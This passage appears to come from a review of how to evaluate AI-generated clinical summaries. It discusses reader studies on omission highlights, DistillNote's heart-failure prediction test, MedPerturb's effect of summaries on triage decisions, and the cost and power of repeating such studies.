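The main result was a rise in omission detection from 50.4% without highlights to 79.0% with them, while review time barely changed (11.4 and 11.3 minutes). But the 79.0% includes every omission that the software highlighted, whether or not the clinician paid attention to it. By that measure, a clinician who did nothing would have scored 56.7%, higher than the clinicians' average without highlights. The clinicians' own detection rose by 9.9 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

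The differences between clinicians were much larger than this gain. With the highlights off, the best clinician's rate of finding omissions was 50 percentage points higher than the worst's. If only some clinicians had used the software, a difference that large could have hidden its effect or been mistaken for one. Each reader should therefore work both with and without the highlights.

The highlights did not make the edited summaries better. In a GPT-5 check of 70 of them, editing had lowered the omission rate by about 12 points both with and without the highlights. GPT-5 had also decided what counted as an omission, using one reference summary per document. By its labels, only 17.7% of the sentences the software highlighted and 15.2% of those the clinicians marked were omissions, so the clinicians may have had a broader idea of what was important. They were also co-authors of the study,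 which could have affected how carefully they used the highlights.

### Making a decision from the summary alone

A functional test checks whether someone can make a decision as well from the summary as from the full record. In *DistillNote*, Boll, Boll and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with language models in place of clinicians. They had the models write three kinds of summary for 64,734 hospital admission notes from MIMIC-IV, a successor to MIMIC-III. They then trained models to predict a heart failure diagnosis from either the full notes or one kind of summary. The scores below are averages over three models. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is closely related to average precision.

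| Text given to the model | Average words | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full note | 412 | 0.938 | 0.849 |
| One-step summary | 262 | 0.927 | 0.820 |
| Structured summary (four topics) | 195 | 0.921 | 0.805 |
| Distilled summary (a summary of the structured one) | 87 | 0.900 | 0.783 |

The distilled summaries lowered AUROC by 4% and AUPRC by 8%. Boll and colleagues call them about 20 times smaller than the notes, but by word count they are only about five times shorter.

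Two clinicians also compared pairs of summaries for 18 notes without knowing how the models had produced them. They preferred the one-step summary to the distilled one in 9 of 12 comparisons, both for relevance and for usefulness in making decisions. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. A model judge also scored the one-step summaries highest for relevance. It scored the distilled ones highest for factual accuracy, even though they were the worst for predicting heart failure. Shorter summaries have less room for both false statements and evidence.

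The test is easy to repeat because it needs no expert time, but it is a limited substitute for a specialist's decision. The notes included past illnesses and medications, so the models may often have needed only to find a known heart condition or a heart drug. The models also trained on thousands of similar summaries, which a radiologist would not do. A version for record search could give some radiologists the summary and others the full record, ask each to estimate the probability of a brain tumor, and compare the answers with the final diagnosis.

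### When a summary changes the decision

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested human decisions using 100 written case descriptions. Two copies of GPT-4 acted out a doctor-patient conversation for each case, and GPT-4 then summarized the patient's answers. For each version of a case, three medical students from a group of 36 decided whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, or needed resources such as a test or referral. No student saw two versions of the same case.

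With the summaries, the students recommended home management over 30% more often and recommended resources 20% less often than with the original descriptions. They also agreed with each other less. The team called the summaries "good by most quality metrics", although their average ROUGE-1 score against the original descriptions was only 0.387. Summaries with higher ROUGE-1 scores tended to get slightly fewer recommendations to come in (r = −0.24). The study didn't define correct answers, so it can't show whether the decisions got worse.

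The summaries may not have caused the shift in the students' decisions, because information could also change during the simulated conversation. One original case describes a 45-year-old man with a rash and gives physical examination findings. The summary omits his age and sex, presents the findings as his own account, and adds that he has no known allergies, which the original never mentions. The students' decisions also shifted when they read the conversations themselves.

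Four language models answered the same questions, and their average recommendations were nearly the same whether they read the original descriptions or the summaries. A functional test that uses only models, like DistillNote's, could therefore miss a change in what clinicians do.

### Whether patients fare better

None of these studies tested the third claim. A test would randomly assign patients, or whole shifts of radiologists, to work with or without the tool and then count missed diagnoses, repeat scans and delays in treatment. Such studies have to be large because serious errors are uncommon. If radiologists missed an important finding in 2% of patients and the tool halved that rate, a trial would need about 2,300 patients per group for 80% power.

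### Reader studies for every new model version

One objection to reader studies is that they cost too much to repeat for each new model version. They can also go out of date quickly. By the time the study by Serapio and colleagues appeared in August 2026, Anthropic had released several successors to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The clinicians who worked with Bedi and colleagues saw highlights from an earlier version of CARE, and the version in the paper does not reproduce those highlights.

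Testing a summary in practice is costly but sometimes affordable. Gourabathina and colleagues paid $60 an hour, and each case took about five minutes, so 2,400 readings of 800 texts would have cost about $12,000. Radiologists charge more and need longer. If six of them each read 40 cases once, at ten minutes per case, the study would take 40 hours, compared with about 22 hours for two raters to score two tools on 30 cases with PDSQI-9. Even then, the study would be too small to detect a modest benefit. If the radiologists made the right diagnosis in 60% of cases without the summary, the smallest rise the study could reliably detect would be to about 77%, even if all the readings were independent.

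Checking the ratings against one reader study costs less than running a new study for every update. The evaluator runs the study with several versions of the tool that clearly differ in quality and has experts rate the same summaries. If radiologists do better with the higher-rated versions, the evaluator can use ratings alone to check later updates. A study of only one version can show whether higher-rated summaries help more, but not whether ratings can rank versions.

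DistillNote gives some support for this approach, but only for certain criteria. Relevance ratings favored the one-step summaries, which also gave the best predictions of the three kinds, but factual accuracy scores favored the kind that gave the worst predictions. This evidence is weak because there were only three kinds of summary and a model made the predictions. The evaluator therefore has to check each criterion separately and reuse only those that predict how well radiologists perform.

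Ratings are most likely to remain valid after small updates that keep the same format, length and readers. A new model may make different kinds of errors, such as leaving out facts instead of inventing them, and raters may not notice the change. After changing the model or greatly shortening the summaries, the hospital should repeat at least a small reader study before relying on the old ratings.
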